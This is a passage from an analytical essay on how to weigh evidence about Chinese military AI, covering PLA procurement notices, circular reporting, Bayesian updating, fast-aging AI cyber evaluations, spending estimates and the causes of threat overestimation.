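Readers can't check the notices, which are no longer online. Because the notices are sensitive, the study quotes from them without citing individual documents. An outsider who doubts the figure of 80 aircraft, or wonders whether a qualification followed a quoted sentence, has to ask the researchers, who invite questions. This is no reason to suspect them of error, and they compared translations with the Chinese originals during their review, but the public evidence for the 80-aircraft request is their description of it.

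### From "wants" to "is delivering"

In March 2026 the same three researchers published *China's AI Arsenal* in Foreign Affairs, drawing on three years of PLA procurement requests. They conceded that Chinese state media may oversell new systems, but wrote that "our analysis shows that the PLA is delivering". Their first example was drone swarms that can coordinate attacks, though they wrote only that the PLA "is developing" these. Their study a month earlier had found no way to tell whether the requests had produced anything that worked.

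The essay's wording is strong, but its argument is reasonable. Many quick, cheap experiments should help the PLA learn faster, even if some projects fail. The researchers also warn that building autonomous drones is much easier than using them well on a contested battlefield, and that the PLA lacks combat experience and some of the data it needs. The notices support the word "delivering" if it means that the PLA has followed up its speeches by trying to buy things, but many readers will have taken it to mean that the systems work.

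Shimabukuro (2026), who wrote with help from the AI search tool Perplexity, summarised the essay five days after it appeared. He gave its subtitle as "The PLA's Tech Strategy Is Working" and its thesis as the claim that the PLA was turning its ambitions into "concrete capabilities" that were "beginning to work at scale". The notices could not show that any capabilities were working. The Decoder, a technology news site, wrote more carefully in its headline that the documents show how China's army "wants to" weaponise AI.

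### Contracts are evidence of a purchase

CSET's other procurement study, by McFaul and colleagues, covers the same two years and uses 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards. They record a later stage of procurement, after the PLA had chosen a supplier. The researchers counted 3,789 organisations that bid and 1,560 that won at least one contract.

Most of the contracts were small. The 2,090 notices that gave a value add up to $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. Even if China's military budget were only $200 billion a year, that total would be about 0.13% of two years' spending. The total isn't an estimate of what the PLA spends on AI, because 767 notices gave no value and the data exclude classified contracts.

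McFaul and colleagues found 1,039 awards from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, a rise of about 20%, although their text gives 16%. They excluded January to April of both years because some of the 2023 notices were missing. They conclude that the PLA significantly expanded its purchases of AI. It probably did, but the figures could also rise if buyers chose to publish a larger share of their awards.

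The ratio of 2,857 awards to 9,000 requests, about a third, does not show how often a request leads to a contract, because the studies were not designed to follow individual requests through to awards, and some of the awards must have come from requests made before 2023. The navy could also contract for a ship-recognition model and never use the software. To show that the software was fielded, an analyst would want a record that the navy had accepted it, followed by signs that crews were training with it.

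### Reuters and the DeepSeek tenders

Reuters published a review of papers, patents and procurement records in October 2025. The version BusinessWorld printed begins with the P60, a vehicle from the state-owned arms manufacturer Norinco, and describes it as "capable of autonomously conducting combat-support operations at 50 kilometers per hour". Norinco had unveiled it that February, and Communist Party officials promoted it in press statements. This is fair evidence that the vehicle exists, but the claim about its autonomy comes from people who wanted to advertise it.

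Further down in the story, Reuters says that it could not establish whether all the products had been built, and that patents don't necessarily indicate working technology. Reuters found a dozen tenders from that year indicating the use of DeepSeek's models, and one mentioning Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. About two dozen tenders and patents concerned drones that would recognise and track targets or fly in formation with little human help. The claim that software running on Huawei chips could rapidly identify targets in satellite images came from a white paper that a company had written to promote its services. DeepSeek, Norinco and China's defence ministry did not respond to Reuters' questions.

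Reuters also drew on the study by Cheung and Lau, which their think tank, the Jamestown Foundation, gave it before publication. Cheung and Lau found dozens of PLA procurement documents from the previous six months that called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. These were a tiny proportion of the total, since the procurement website posts around 25,000 notices a day, or several million in six months, though most of the rest presumably had nothing to do with software. Cheung and Lau write in their summary that the PLA "is adopting" systems like DeepSeek, but in their conclusion they call adoption "nascent". A reader who sees only the summary could overestimate how far adoption has gone.

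Some of the study's evidence goes beyond requests. The study lists companies that had won DeepSeek-related contracts, and a senior engineer at a state aircraft design institute said publicly that his team was using DeepSeek. He was talking about aeronautical research, so his statement is good evidence of use in a design office but not in a fighting unit.

### The House report on Chinese models

On 20 November 2026, two committees of the US House of Representatives released a joint report on Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and test. The press release, *Joint Investigation Report* (House Select Committee on China, 2026), describes an investigation into how American companies had built these models into their products. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) is also mainly about how American companies used the models.

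The report's passages on the PLA cite several procurement notices, according to Prokerala's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), a story from the Indian news agency IANS:

- In October 2024 the PLA wanted to run models from Zhipu, another Chinese developer, on a military office network.
- In January 2026 it sought servers for an "intelligent command information system" that would support development work with Qwen and DeepSeek.
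- A request for comments in May concerned models that had to work on an internal network without internet access, and it named DeepSeek, Qwen and two other families.
- On 2 July it wanted DeepSeek or Qwen to help write medical records and assist with clinical decisions.
- On 10 July it specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, a training environment where staff practise on computer systems. The model was to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

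The committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. In a separate annex, they said that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times. They had "moderate confidence" that these visits indicated a channel between the unit and Zhipu. The committees did not report what the visitors discussed.

The news agency's headline said that China's military "sought" DeepSeek. On the same day, the website ChinaTechNews published *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), whose first sentence says that the military "is actively using" DeepSeek and Qwen for sophisticated cyber training. The next sentence uses "sought" again. A disclaimer says that the story came from an agency feed and that AI had refined it. Within a day of the report's release, a person or a program had changed "sought"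 to "is using".

A notice that names an open-weight model is more informative than one that asks for "intelligent software", because foreign analysts can test the model themselves. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says in its foreword that an American AI developer found Zhipu's newest open-weight model able to build complete cyber exploits without human help. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date. These assessments are strong evidence that the PLA has access to a powerful cyber tool, because anyone can download the model. It is still unknown whether PLA units have connected such a model to their own tools and learned to use it.

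### One notice counted five times

Suppose an analyst initially puts the chance that the PLA has fielded a certain system at 10%, then finds a notice from two years ago in which the PLA asked for it. If the system is in service today, there is a 90% chance that such a notice would have appeared. If it isn't, the chance is still 60%, because armies ask for many things they never receive. These figures are invented.

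An analyst might start with a 10% chance that a system is in service, then find a notice that had a 90% chance of appearing if the system is in service and a 60% chance if it isn't. The analyst should then raise the estimate to 0.1 × 0.9 divided by (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6), or about 14%. The increase is small because the notice is only one and a half times as likely to appear if the system is in service as if it isn't.

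Next, the analyst reads a think-tank study, a news agency story, two newspaper articles and a legislative report, all describing the same notice. If none adds new evidence, the estimated probability that the system is in service should stay at 14%. But an analyst who mistakes them for five independent findings will multiply the odds by 1.5 each time. The estimate then goes from 10% to 14%, 20%, 27%, 36% and finally about 46%, although the analyst has gained no new evidence since the first report.

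In circular reporting, a claim seems to have several independent sources, but they all got it from the same place. Sometimes the claim returns to the organisation that first made it, which then takes it for confirmation.

Readers of the published work on Chinese military AI can easily mistake repeated reports for independent evidence. A reader might find Reuters' review in the Taipei Times and again in BusinessWorld, then find the Jamestown study that Reuters used. Reuters saw some tenders itself, so its review partly confirms that such tenders exist, but the reprints add no evidence. The requests in CSET's study also appear in the Foreign Affairs essay, The Decoder's article and Shimabukuro's summary, but all four depend on the same researchers' reading of the notices.

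It can be hard to tell whether two notices describe the same project. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick, April 2026) describes a notice published in March 2025 by a military unit in Anhui Province. The unit wanted a cyber range that would work with DeepSeek and other large models and be capable of "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". The House report's notice of 10 July has the same purpose and uses the same two phrases. Two units may have wanted similar ranges and one copied the other's wording, or one unit may have advertised twice. Analysts should compare the original notices before counting two cyber ranges.

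One piece of evidence of a different kind can change an estimate more than many repetitions can. Suppose the analyst, whose estimate is now 14%, finds amateur photographs of an ordinary unit training with the system. If such photographs would appear 50% of the time when the system is in service and only 2% of the time when it isn't, the estimate should rise to about 81%.

Analysts also have to ask what a notice is evidence for. If the question is whether the PLA already had the system when it published the notice, the probabilities might be reversed, since an army is more likely to advertise for something it lacks. If the chance of a notice were 60% with the system in service and 90% without it, the notice would lower the estimated probability that the PLA had the system from 10% to about 7%.

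### What large collections can show

A large collection of procurement notices is much better evidence of what the PLA wants and whom it buys from than of what its units can do. In Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, Bresnick calls the procurement documents "unusually direct evidence" of what the PLA's investments in AI look like in practice. This is a fair description, because official speeches praise intelligentization in general terms, whereas a procurement notice has to specify what suppliers should build.

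Probasco and colleagues found many requests for ways to detect submarines and track ships, and they infer that the PLA wants to counter American strengths at sea. One officer's fanciful idea could explain a single strange notice, but not dozens of similar ones from different units. The inference about priorities doesn't depend on whether any of the projects succeeded. The researchers chose not to count requests by task, partly because many involve more than one, so the inference does depend on their judgement. The notices are also skewed towards what the PLA was willing to advertise to companies outside the traditional arms industry.

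The evidence about suppliers is stronger. Eleven of the 15 organisations that won the most contracts in the study by McFaul and colleagues were state-owned companies or research institutions with defence ties. But of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, nearly three-quarters were companies that did not report state ownership. The researchers acknowledge that some of these probably have informal ties to the state. Even so, a government that wanted to restrict sales to the PLA's suppliers would miss most of them if it listed only the traditional arms manufacturers.

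Several groups have found evidence that the PLA wants American chips. Reuters found 35 patent applications by academics at military-linked universities that mentioned Nvidia's A100 chip, compared with 15 AI-related patents that cited Huawei's Ascend hardware. WireScreen, a company that analyses Chinese business records, found the A100 in 177 procurement records. McFaul and Bresnick report hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. These requests may overlap with WireScreen's records, but the patent applications are separate documents with a different purpose, so the agreement between the two kinds of record strengthens the evidence.

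A request for a chip doesn't prove that the buyer got it. McFaul and Bresnick write in a heading that the PLA "is acquiring" advanced American chips, but most of their evidence consists of requests, and they say that they can't assess how widely the PLA uses such chips. Tom's Hardware likewise wrote in a headline that the Chinese military had been "acquiring" Nvidia chips, but wrote in the line below that institutions linked to it had "asked for" them. WireScreen found failed tenders and supplier shortages, so some buyers evidently didn't get the chips they requested. Patents are better evidence of possession. The PLA's Rocket Force engineering university said in a patent filing from June 2025 that it had used A100s to train a system for detecting targets in remote-sensing images, though the filing doesn't establish whether it bought them before the United States banned their export in 2022.

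Nvidia has replied that the quantities are trivial, since an advanced AI system usually takes at least 100,000 chips. That is a fair objection to the claim that the PLA is training its own rival to the best commercial models. But a PLA laboratory that asked for 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in May 2025 wanted them for research with existing DeepSeek and Qwen models, and 16 are plenty for running models of that size. Many notices also require Chinese hardware, so the records are better evidence that the PLA still wants American chips than that it can't manage without them.

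Finally, a lack of public proof that a system is in service is only weak evidence that it isn't. Suppose there would be only a 30% chance of public confirmation if the PLA had fielded the system in the earlier example. An analyst who starts with an estimate of 14%, searches thoroughly and finds nothing should lower that estimate only to about 10%. Success may even make a project harder to see. McFaul and colleagues note that a company that does well on a public contract can gain access to contracts that the PLA awards privately. The public record might then show the first experiment but not the large order that followed. The PLA would also probably not buy major weapons systems through a public website, so their absence from CSET's 9,000 requests is very weak evidence about whether it is building AI into its missiles and warships.

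## Outdated and misread evidence

A document that is authentic and was accurate when written can still mislead an analyst, because the facts may have changed since then or the analyst may misread it.

### Four dates

An analyst needs four dates to tell how old a piece of evidence is: when the event happened, when somebody published an account of it, when the analyst collected that account, and when somebody cites it. The PLA published its request for a system to control 80 aircraft in 2023 or 2024, and had presumably wanted one before that. CSET's researchers collected the notice later and described it in a study in February 2026. A newspaper that cites the study in December 2026 is reporting what the PLA wanted two or three years earlier, but its readers see only the study's recent date.

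Journalists can also report an old event as news. On 9 June 2026 Bloomberg reported that China was preparing a five-year, 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) plan for a national network of data centres. Trivium China's *China’s USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) pointed out the next day that Chinese officials had projected the same total in January 2025. Bloomberg's story may still have contained something new, such as the requirement that at least 80% of the chips be Chinese. But an analyst who filed the projection under 2025 and the story under 2026 could easily count the same 2 trillion yuan twice.

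### How fast evidence about AI ages

Evidence about AI models goes out of date much faster than evidence about ships or missiles. Cyber tests of advanced models by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, show how fast. AISI builds simulated company networks, gives a model access to one, and records how far the model gets in taking it over. One network, The Last Ones, is small and weakly defended. A full attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. No model completed all 32 steps until April 2026. By December, two models had taken over Zero Energy, AISI's hardest network, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

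| Results published | Model | Network | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 attempts |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | None |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 attempts |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 attempts |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | All 11 runs that finished |
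| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | All 12 runs |

An analyst who read in April that Mythos Preview could not get through Cooling Tower was correctly informed, but by May this was no longer true of the latest version, which had the same name. Zero Energy was out of date as a test almost as soon as it was ready. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the test took five months to design, build and secure, and that the institute's chief executive had expected it to hold for a lot longer. Even this prompt report came about three weeks after the institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra on 10–13 November.

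AISI has also estimated the length of cyber tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had lowered the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, and according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the next two models it reported on did much better than either trend.

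If a quantity doubles every *d* months, a figure that is *t* months old is too low by a factor of 2^(t/d). An 18-month-old figure is too low by a factor of about 5 if the doubling time is 8 months, and about 14 if it is 4.7 months. An analyst who corrects an old figure for its age may still get an estimate that is far too low, because the estimated growth rate may also be out of date. AISI warns that its curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law.

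These tests are weak evidence of what a military cyber unit could do against an alert opponent. In the Zero Energy tests, the institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and an error in the set-up gave the models extra access at the start.

Evidence about a force's leaders and organisation usually ages more slowly, but it can become outdated suddenly. In January 2026 China's defence ministry announced investigations of two senior generals, Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, calls them the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. Five of the six members Xi appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022 have now gone, so a careful 2025 study of the high command may describe a leadership that no longer exists.

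### Old results and old plans

An old test result usually makes a rival look weaker than it is, because the best available models keep improving. An old plan can make it look stronger, because its owner may have cancelled the plan. Leia Wang writes in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* that Chinese companies and local governments proposed more than 500 data centre projects in 2023 and 2024. Developers have since scrapped more than 100 projects, and many of the centres that opened have stood idle or run at 20% to 30% of capacity. An analyst who added up the plans from 2024 would overestimate the computing power that China has today. The idle centres are still part of China's capacity, since the government could use them in an emergency.

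An analyst who relies on a 2024 list of planned data centres and a 2024 test of a Chinese model might overestimate China's computing power and underestimate its software in the same report. These two errors do not reliably cancel out. Chinese military journals have a similar problem when they cite American plans that are years out of date.

### Less access to Chinese research

Analysts can't always replace an old document with a newer one. Foreign scholars of the PLA have long relied on CNKI, China's largest academic database. In March 2023 CNKI told universities and libraries abroad that from 1 April it would suspend their access to several collections, including dissertations, conference papers and statistical yearbooks. It cited Chinese rules on sending data abroad. Many foreign subscribers could still read its journal articles. In May 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that Beijing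 had restricted foreign access to Chinese data partly in response to American think-tank reports, including CSET's, that had used such material.

Losing access to dissertations is serious because they often describe an experiment in more detail than a journal article does, including what went wrong. Analysts can still use dissertations they downloaded before April 2023, but that evidence gets older every year. Gaps in the record are also harder to interpret. If a line of research disappears after 2023, the PLA may have dropped it or classified it, or the work may be in a dissertation that foreigners can no longer open.

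### What "intelligent" means

The Chinese word *zhineng* means "intelligent" or "smart". *Rengong zhineng* is artificial intelligence, but a *zhineng shouji* is only a smartphone. If the PLA asks for an "intelligent" warehouse, it may want machine learning to predict which spare parts a brigade will need, or it may want conveyor belts and barcode readers. English has the same ambiguity. The "smart bombs" that American aircraft dropped in the Vietnam War contained no machine learning.

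Estimates of AI research can vary widely depending on which words count as evidence of AI. In the CSET study *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, Acharya and Arnold (2019) examined 594 projects for which the Chinese government had invited research proposals. When they counted every project whose own or parent programme's description used words related to AI, "smart" systems, autonomy or robotics, 85 qualified. When they required an explicit mention of AI or intelligent systems, or of a method such as neural networks, only 22 did. The stricter rule may still have included some ordinary automation, because it accepted the phrase "intelligent systems".

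The same problem affects American figures. *A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D* (Colvin, Liu and colleagues, 2020) used the definition from the US government's research budget, which counts a project as AI only if it doesn't belong mainly under another heading, such as robotics. For fiscal 2020 that budget listed $654 million of non-defence projects under AI, and a further $319 million of AI work under other headings. Comparing a broad Chinese total with the narrow American one would make China's spending look too high relative to America's, even if both figures were correct.

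Counts drawn from newspapers also need careful reading. Lim searched more than 145,000 articles from the PLA's official newspaper, the People's Liberation Army Daily. Articles asserting that human commanders have the final say over AI more than tripled, from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. But the paper's articles about AI also increased over that period, from 967 to 2,513, so the share making this assertion rose only from about 4.7% to 6.1%. Lim says that such counts show how often the paper frames an issue in a certain way, but not what officers privately believe. They also don't show what equipment units have.

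### ChatBIT

In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the PLA had built a military chatbot, ChatBIT, on Llama, a family of open-weight models from the American company Meta. Reuters had found a paper from that June by six researchers at three institutions, including two under the PLA's Academy of Military Science. They had further trained an early 13-billion-parameter Llama model to answer military questions. They wrote that ChatBIT outperformed some other models that were roughly 90% as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4.

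The paper is good evidence of a research project, but a reader could easily mistake it for a sign of a large programme to build Chinese military AI on American models. The researchers used only about 100,000 records of military dialogue for the extra training, which is very little for a language model. They did not explain how they measured performance or say whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service. They also used an old Llama model, which Meta released in February 2023. Meta had published much stronger ones by the time Reuters wrote about ChatBIT.

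Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation told Reuters that the ChatBIT paper was the first substantial evidence of PLA experts systematically researching open models for military use. One paper by six people can't establish that the research was systematic. The PLA's later requests for tools based on DeepSeek support something close to Cheung's conclusion, but DeepSeek's models are Chinese, so the requests don't make ChatBIT more important.

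### Months behind in models, years from the battlefield

Chinese AI companies are close behind American ones. The best Chinese models trail the leading American ones by about 7 months, according to an estimate by the research group Epoch AI, cited in August by the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies (BOFIT, 2026). On cyber tasks, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that two Chinese open-weight models lag the frontier by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models through most of 2025.

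These figures measure how long ago American companies were at the same level, not how long China will need to catch up. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on short cyber tasks as a model Anthropic released in February. Between those dates, Mythos Preview made one of the largest jumps AISI had ever seen. AISI did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat that jump, and it warned against drawing conclusions about other abilities from cyber tests.

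A gap of about 7 months between American and Chinese models does not show that China's armed forces are also 7 months behind. The Cipher Brief, an American national security publication, calls the gap between models "effectively meaningless from a military standpoint", because armed forces need years to absorb AI. It gives no source, but a hypothetical example shows why adoption time could matter more. Suppose that an American company finishes a model in January 2026, a Chinese company matches it in August, and the US military takes five years to field a system based on it. The American system enters service in January 2031. If the PLA needs only three years, its system enters service in August 2029, 17 months before the American one. If the PLA needs six years, its system enters service in August 2032, 19 months after the American one.

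"Effectively meaningless" is still too strong, because some military uses don't take years to set up. A headquarters could install an open-weight model on its office network within weeks, and a cyber unit may need little more than the model, some computers and skilled operators. A gap of several months could determine whether that unit can break into a network.

The Cipher Brief itself draws military conclusions from civilian evidence too readily. It cites a Stanford University index that ranks the United States 24th in the world for AI adoption, at 28%, compared with 61% for Singapore. It concedes that these figures describe the civilian economy, but says the pattern "maps uncomfortably" onto the Pentagon's record. The same reasoning would suggest that Singapore's armed forces use AI about twice as much as America's, which few people would conclude from this index.

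Analysts have better reason to connect civilian and military strength in China's case. Kot (2025) argues in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* that outsiders struggle to tell China's civilian technology from its military technology, partly because private companies are subordinate to the state and civilian industry is closely tied to the defence industry. Those ties probably let the PLA obtain a good civilian model if it wants one, but they don't give its units practice in using it.

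### Assuming the rival wants the same things

Mirror-imaging is the assumption that a rival has one's own goals and would pursue them in the same way. An American analyst may naturally assume that China, like leading American AI companies, is trying to build models that surpass people at almost everything. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) argues that Chinese developers are instead competing to make other kinds of progress, because of constraints on their industry and Beijing's policy priorities.

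Other Chinese evidence fits this view. Chinese developers had made seven of the world's 28 highest-ranked language models by March 2026, but Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) called the central government's tone on AI in its new Five-Year Plan "remarkably subdued". Leia Wang argues that China's excess of similar AI companies hurts investors but serves Beijing's aim of spreading AI through the economy, because the companies keep cutting their prices.

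Mirror-imaging can distort an estimate in either direction. Bamboo Works' *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* cites Capital Group estimates that major American technology companies will make about $791 billion of capital investments in 2026, compared with $118 billion for their Chinese counterparts. China seems to be far behind if both countries are trying to train the most powerful model, but the gap matters less if China mainly wants cheap models that are good enough for factories and perhaps drones. An analyst who assumes that both countries have the same goal might also wrongly conclude that a new Chinese data centre was for training a giant model, when its owner meant to run small ones for local businesses.

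Chinese aims could change, however. The constraints that Brookings mentions may explain much of the difference, and a company that got many more chips might well use them to train larger models.

Armed forces can also want the same technology for different reasons. Western militaries value decision-support software because it helps them act faster than an enemy. Lim suggests that the PLA wants it because Xi doesn't fully trust his commanders' competence and hopes that machines will compensate for it. The PLA might then be pleased with software that is no faster than an experienced staff but stops an inexperienced one from making bad mistakes. An American officer might assume that the PLA mainly wants speed too, and so underestimate the value of such software to the PLA. Lim infers Xi's motive from the purges and from official writing, so it is a hypothesis, but it can help analysts check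 their assumptions.

### Did China spend tens of billions a year on AI?

US Air Force general VeraLinn Jamieson said in a July 2018 speech that "total spending for artificial intelligence systems in China" had been an estimated $12 billion in 2017 and would reach at least $70 billion by 2020. She did not say that the government would spend this money or that it was for research, and the method behind the estimate was not public.

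Acharya and Arnold found that commentators often confused her figure with government research spending. An article in The Hill in July 2019, for example, compared the $70 billion with the roughly $4 billion that the Pentagon planned to invest in AI research. In another case of circular reporting, MIT Technology Review rightly called the origin of the number "something of a mystery" but still described it as projected Chinese government spending.

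Acharya and Arnold made their own estimate of what China's government spent on AI research and development in 2018. China's finance ministry had reported 436.7 billion yuan ($63 billion) in civilian research and development spending. They used grants and calls for proposals to estimate that AI accounted for 1% to 3% of basic research and 3% to 10% of the rest.

They had much less evidence about defence. The ministry had left 308.8 billion yuan of science spending unexplained. For their upper limit, they assumed that all of this was military, that 60% of it went to research and development, and that AI's share was 10%. They estimated that spending on civilian and military AI research totalled between $2.0 billion and $8.4 billion, and thought the true figure was probably a few billion dollars, about the same order of magnitude as the American government planned to spend on it in fiscal 2020.

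Acharya and Arnold had only low to moderate confidence in that estimate, but they were much more confident that the Chinese government was not spending tens of billions a year on AI research. Even if all the unexplained money was military, their calculation includes only about 622 billion yuan ($90 billion) of research and development spending. AI would have had to account for 22% of that to reach $20 billion, and 78% to reach $70 billion. The project descriptions don't suggest that AI's share was nearly that large. Spending that never appeared in the ministry's accounts could have raised the total, but it would have had to be enormous.

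Colvin and colleagues doubted that anyone could make a credible national estimate, even for civilian research. In three funding programmes, they found only $138 million of Chinese spending in 2018 that was potentially comparable with American federal spending on non-defence AI research. This was a lower bound, so it doesn't contradict CSET's much larger total. The two programmes with good data covered only about a tenth of the government's civilian research spending, they noted, and both they and CSET had looked where they knew there was AI research. If AI's share was smaller elsewhere, CSET's civilian figure is too high, and the claim of tens of billions is even less plausible.

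Commentators also made a misleading comparison between American federal research spending and a $15 billion fund for the AI industry announced by the city of Tianjin. The fund did not appear to be an annual sum, to focus on research or to come from the central government, and Tianjin had not paid the money out.

In November 2019, an official American commission on AI and national security said that China was investing more in AI than the United States, according to the South China Morning Post's *China may be spending far less on AI research than previously thought*. CSET published its estimate a month later.

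CSET's estimate is now out of date. In June 2025 Bank of America projected Chinese spending on AI of between $84 billion and $98 billion, including $56 billion of public investment, according to VoxUkraine's *Control, Innovation, and Billions*. The 2 trillion yuan for data centres would come to about $60 billion a year. Recorded Future judged in *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* in 2025 that government funding for AI was probably higher in China than in the United States, though American private investment was far larger. It is therefore plausible that China now invests tens of billions of dollars a year in AI, much of it public money. An analyst who cites the 2019 study as evidence against this is mistakenly applying an old result to the present.

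Acharya and Arnold measured spending on research, whereas the newer figures include data centres or shares in start-ups. Announced money may also never arrive. By late 2018 China's government guidance funds, which are state-backed venture capital funds, had raised no more than a third of what they had announced. The 7.7 trillion yuan that Leia Wang reports for such funds by the end of 2024 is likewise what investors had committed rather than what they had paid in. The newer totals also do not separate military AI from the rest, so the $56 billion is not an estimate of what China spends on AI for the PLA.

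## Why rivals are overestimated, and when they are underestimated

Overestimating a rival means having a best estimate of its capability that is higher than the truth. If an admiral thinks a rival probably has 40 working drone swarms and it has ten, the admiral has overestimated it. People often use the word more loosely, for any alarming figure that turned out too high. But whoever gave the figure may have been preparing for a bad case, describing a real danger that never came about, or saying something they did not believe.

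A warning can be correct even if the event never happens. An analyst who gives a rival a 30% chance of fielding a system by 2030 thinks it probably won't, and only a run of such forecasts can show whether the percentages are too high. The rival may also change its plans. In the late 1950s American intelligence noticed construction at Polyarnyy Ural in northern Russia that resembled a missile test site. The Soviets abandoned the work in 1959 for reasons that are still unclear, according to a CIA history reprinted by Bird and Bird in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*. An analyst who had forecast a missile base there may have been right about Soviet plans at the time.

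Deliberate exaggeration is harder to establish, because outsiders rarely know what a speaker believes. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* cites a New Yorker report about a claim that Sam Altman of OpenAI made to American intelligence officials in 2017. He reportedly said that an "AGI Manhattan Project" was under way in China, and that his company would need billions of dollars of public money to compete with it. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most things people can.) One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". That may be right, but Altman could also have believed the claim.

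### Preparing for more than one expects

A planning assumption is a deliberately cautious figure that a force uses to prepare. Suppose a navy expects a rival to be able to send 100 drones against one of its ships, with normally distributed uncertainty and a standard deviation of 30 drones. The navy loses four times as much per drone when it underestimates the attack as when it overestimates it.

Preparing for one more drone saves the navy four units if the attack is larger than it had prepared for, and wastes one unit otherwise. Let F be the probability that the attack is no larger than the navy has prepared for. Preparing for one more drone is worthwhile as long as 4 × (1 − F) is greater than F. The two are equal when F is 4/5, so the navy should prepare for the 80th percentile, which is 100 + 0.84 × 30, or about 125 drones. If underestimating does *k* times as much harm as overestimating,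 the right percentile is *k*/(*k* + 1). Any harm from alarming the rival adds to the harm of overestimating, so it lowers *k*.

The navy still expects 100 drones when it prepares for 125, so the extra preparation isn't a misperception. The misperception begins when a minister tells parliament that the rival can probably send 125. If another planner takes that as the best estimate and follows the first planner's sensible rule, adding the same margin again, the navy will prepare for about 150. By its original estimate, there is less than a 5% chance of an attack that large, and preparing for it would make sense only if underestimating did about 20 times as much harm as overestimating.

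In 1959 the American defence secretary, Neil McElroy, testified that the Soviet Union might soon have three times as many intercontinental ballistic missiles as the United States. In January 1960 his successor, Thomas Gates, said that there was no gap, because the intelligence agencies were now judging what the Soviets intended to do rather than what they could do. Senator Lyndon Johnson demanded to know "why the yardstick for measuring this threat was changed". The two secretaries had answered different questions, but to a suspicious senator it looked as if the administration had redefined the threat to make it disappear. In June 1961 the State Department's intelligence chief, Roger Hilsman, asked for estimates to give both the largest force the Soviets could have and the one they probably had.

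### What pushes estimates upward

Worst-case reasoning is an obvious cause of overestimation. An analyst who misses a real threat may face an inquiry, while one who warns of a false threat can say it was better to be safe. Caution can also build up within a single estimate. Suppose a rival's swarm depends on its software, its radio links and the skill of its crews, and that these vary independently. If an analyst assumes the 80th percentile for each, the chance that all three are at least that good is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, so the estimate is much more cautious than the analyst may think.

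Even if agencies don't raise their estimates out of caution, people who pay attention only to the most alarming one will usually overestimate a rival. Suppose five agencies independently estimate the size of a rival's force, and their errors are normally distributed with an average of zero. The highest estimate will be above the truth 31 times out of 32, because it falls below only if all five do. On average it will be about 1.16 standard deviations too high, so if the rival has 100 launchers and the standard deviation is 20, it will average about 123. A newspaper that always reports the highest figure will therefore mislead its readers even if every agency is unbiased. Agencies that share sources also share errors, so their estimates lie closer together and choosing the highest adds less to the error they share.

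The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that states tend to see a rival as more unified and purposeful than it is. Officials know about the quarrels and accidents in their own government, but they see mainly the results of a rival's decisions and look for a plan behind them. The thousands of PLA notices about AI could easily suggest such a plan, whether they come from one strategy or from hundreds of units spending small budgets on whatever interests their officers. An analyst who assumes a single strategy will probably also assume that someone is combining the results into a working force.

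Armed services, companies and lobbyists may also gain when a rival looks frightening. Samm Sacks of New America, a think tank, told Transformer that in Washington one can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, a data company that had won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website urging Californians to oppose a bill on AI safety testing because it would "let China take the lead on AI".

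An interest is a good reason to check a claim, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. The people accused of exaggerating can reasonably reply that companies often know more about the technology than their critics do, and that somebody who believes China is a serious threat might well start a company to counter it. Transformer grants that some of them are true believers with legitimate concerns. Nvidia, by contrast, has reason to play down what the PLA could do with its chips, because it wants to sell them to China, and it has called American export controls "misguided". Critics have interests too. Transformer discloses that its main funder, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded some of the organisations that its article describes as shaping policy on China.

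### The missile gap

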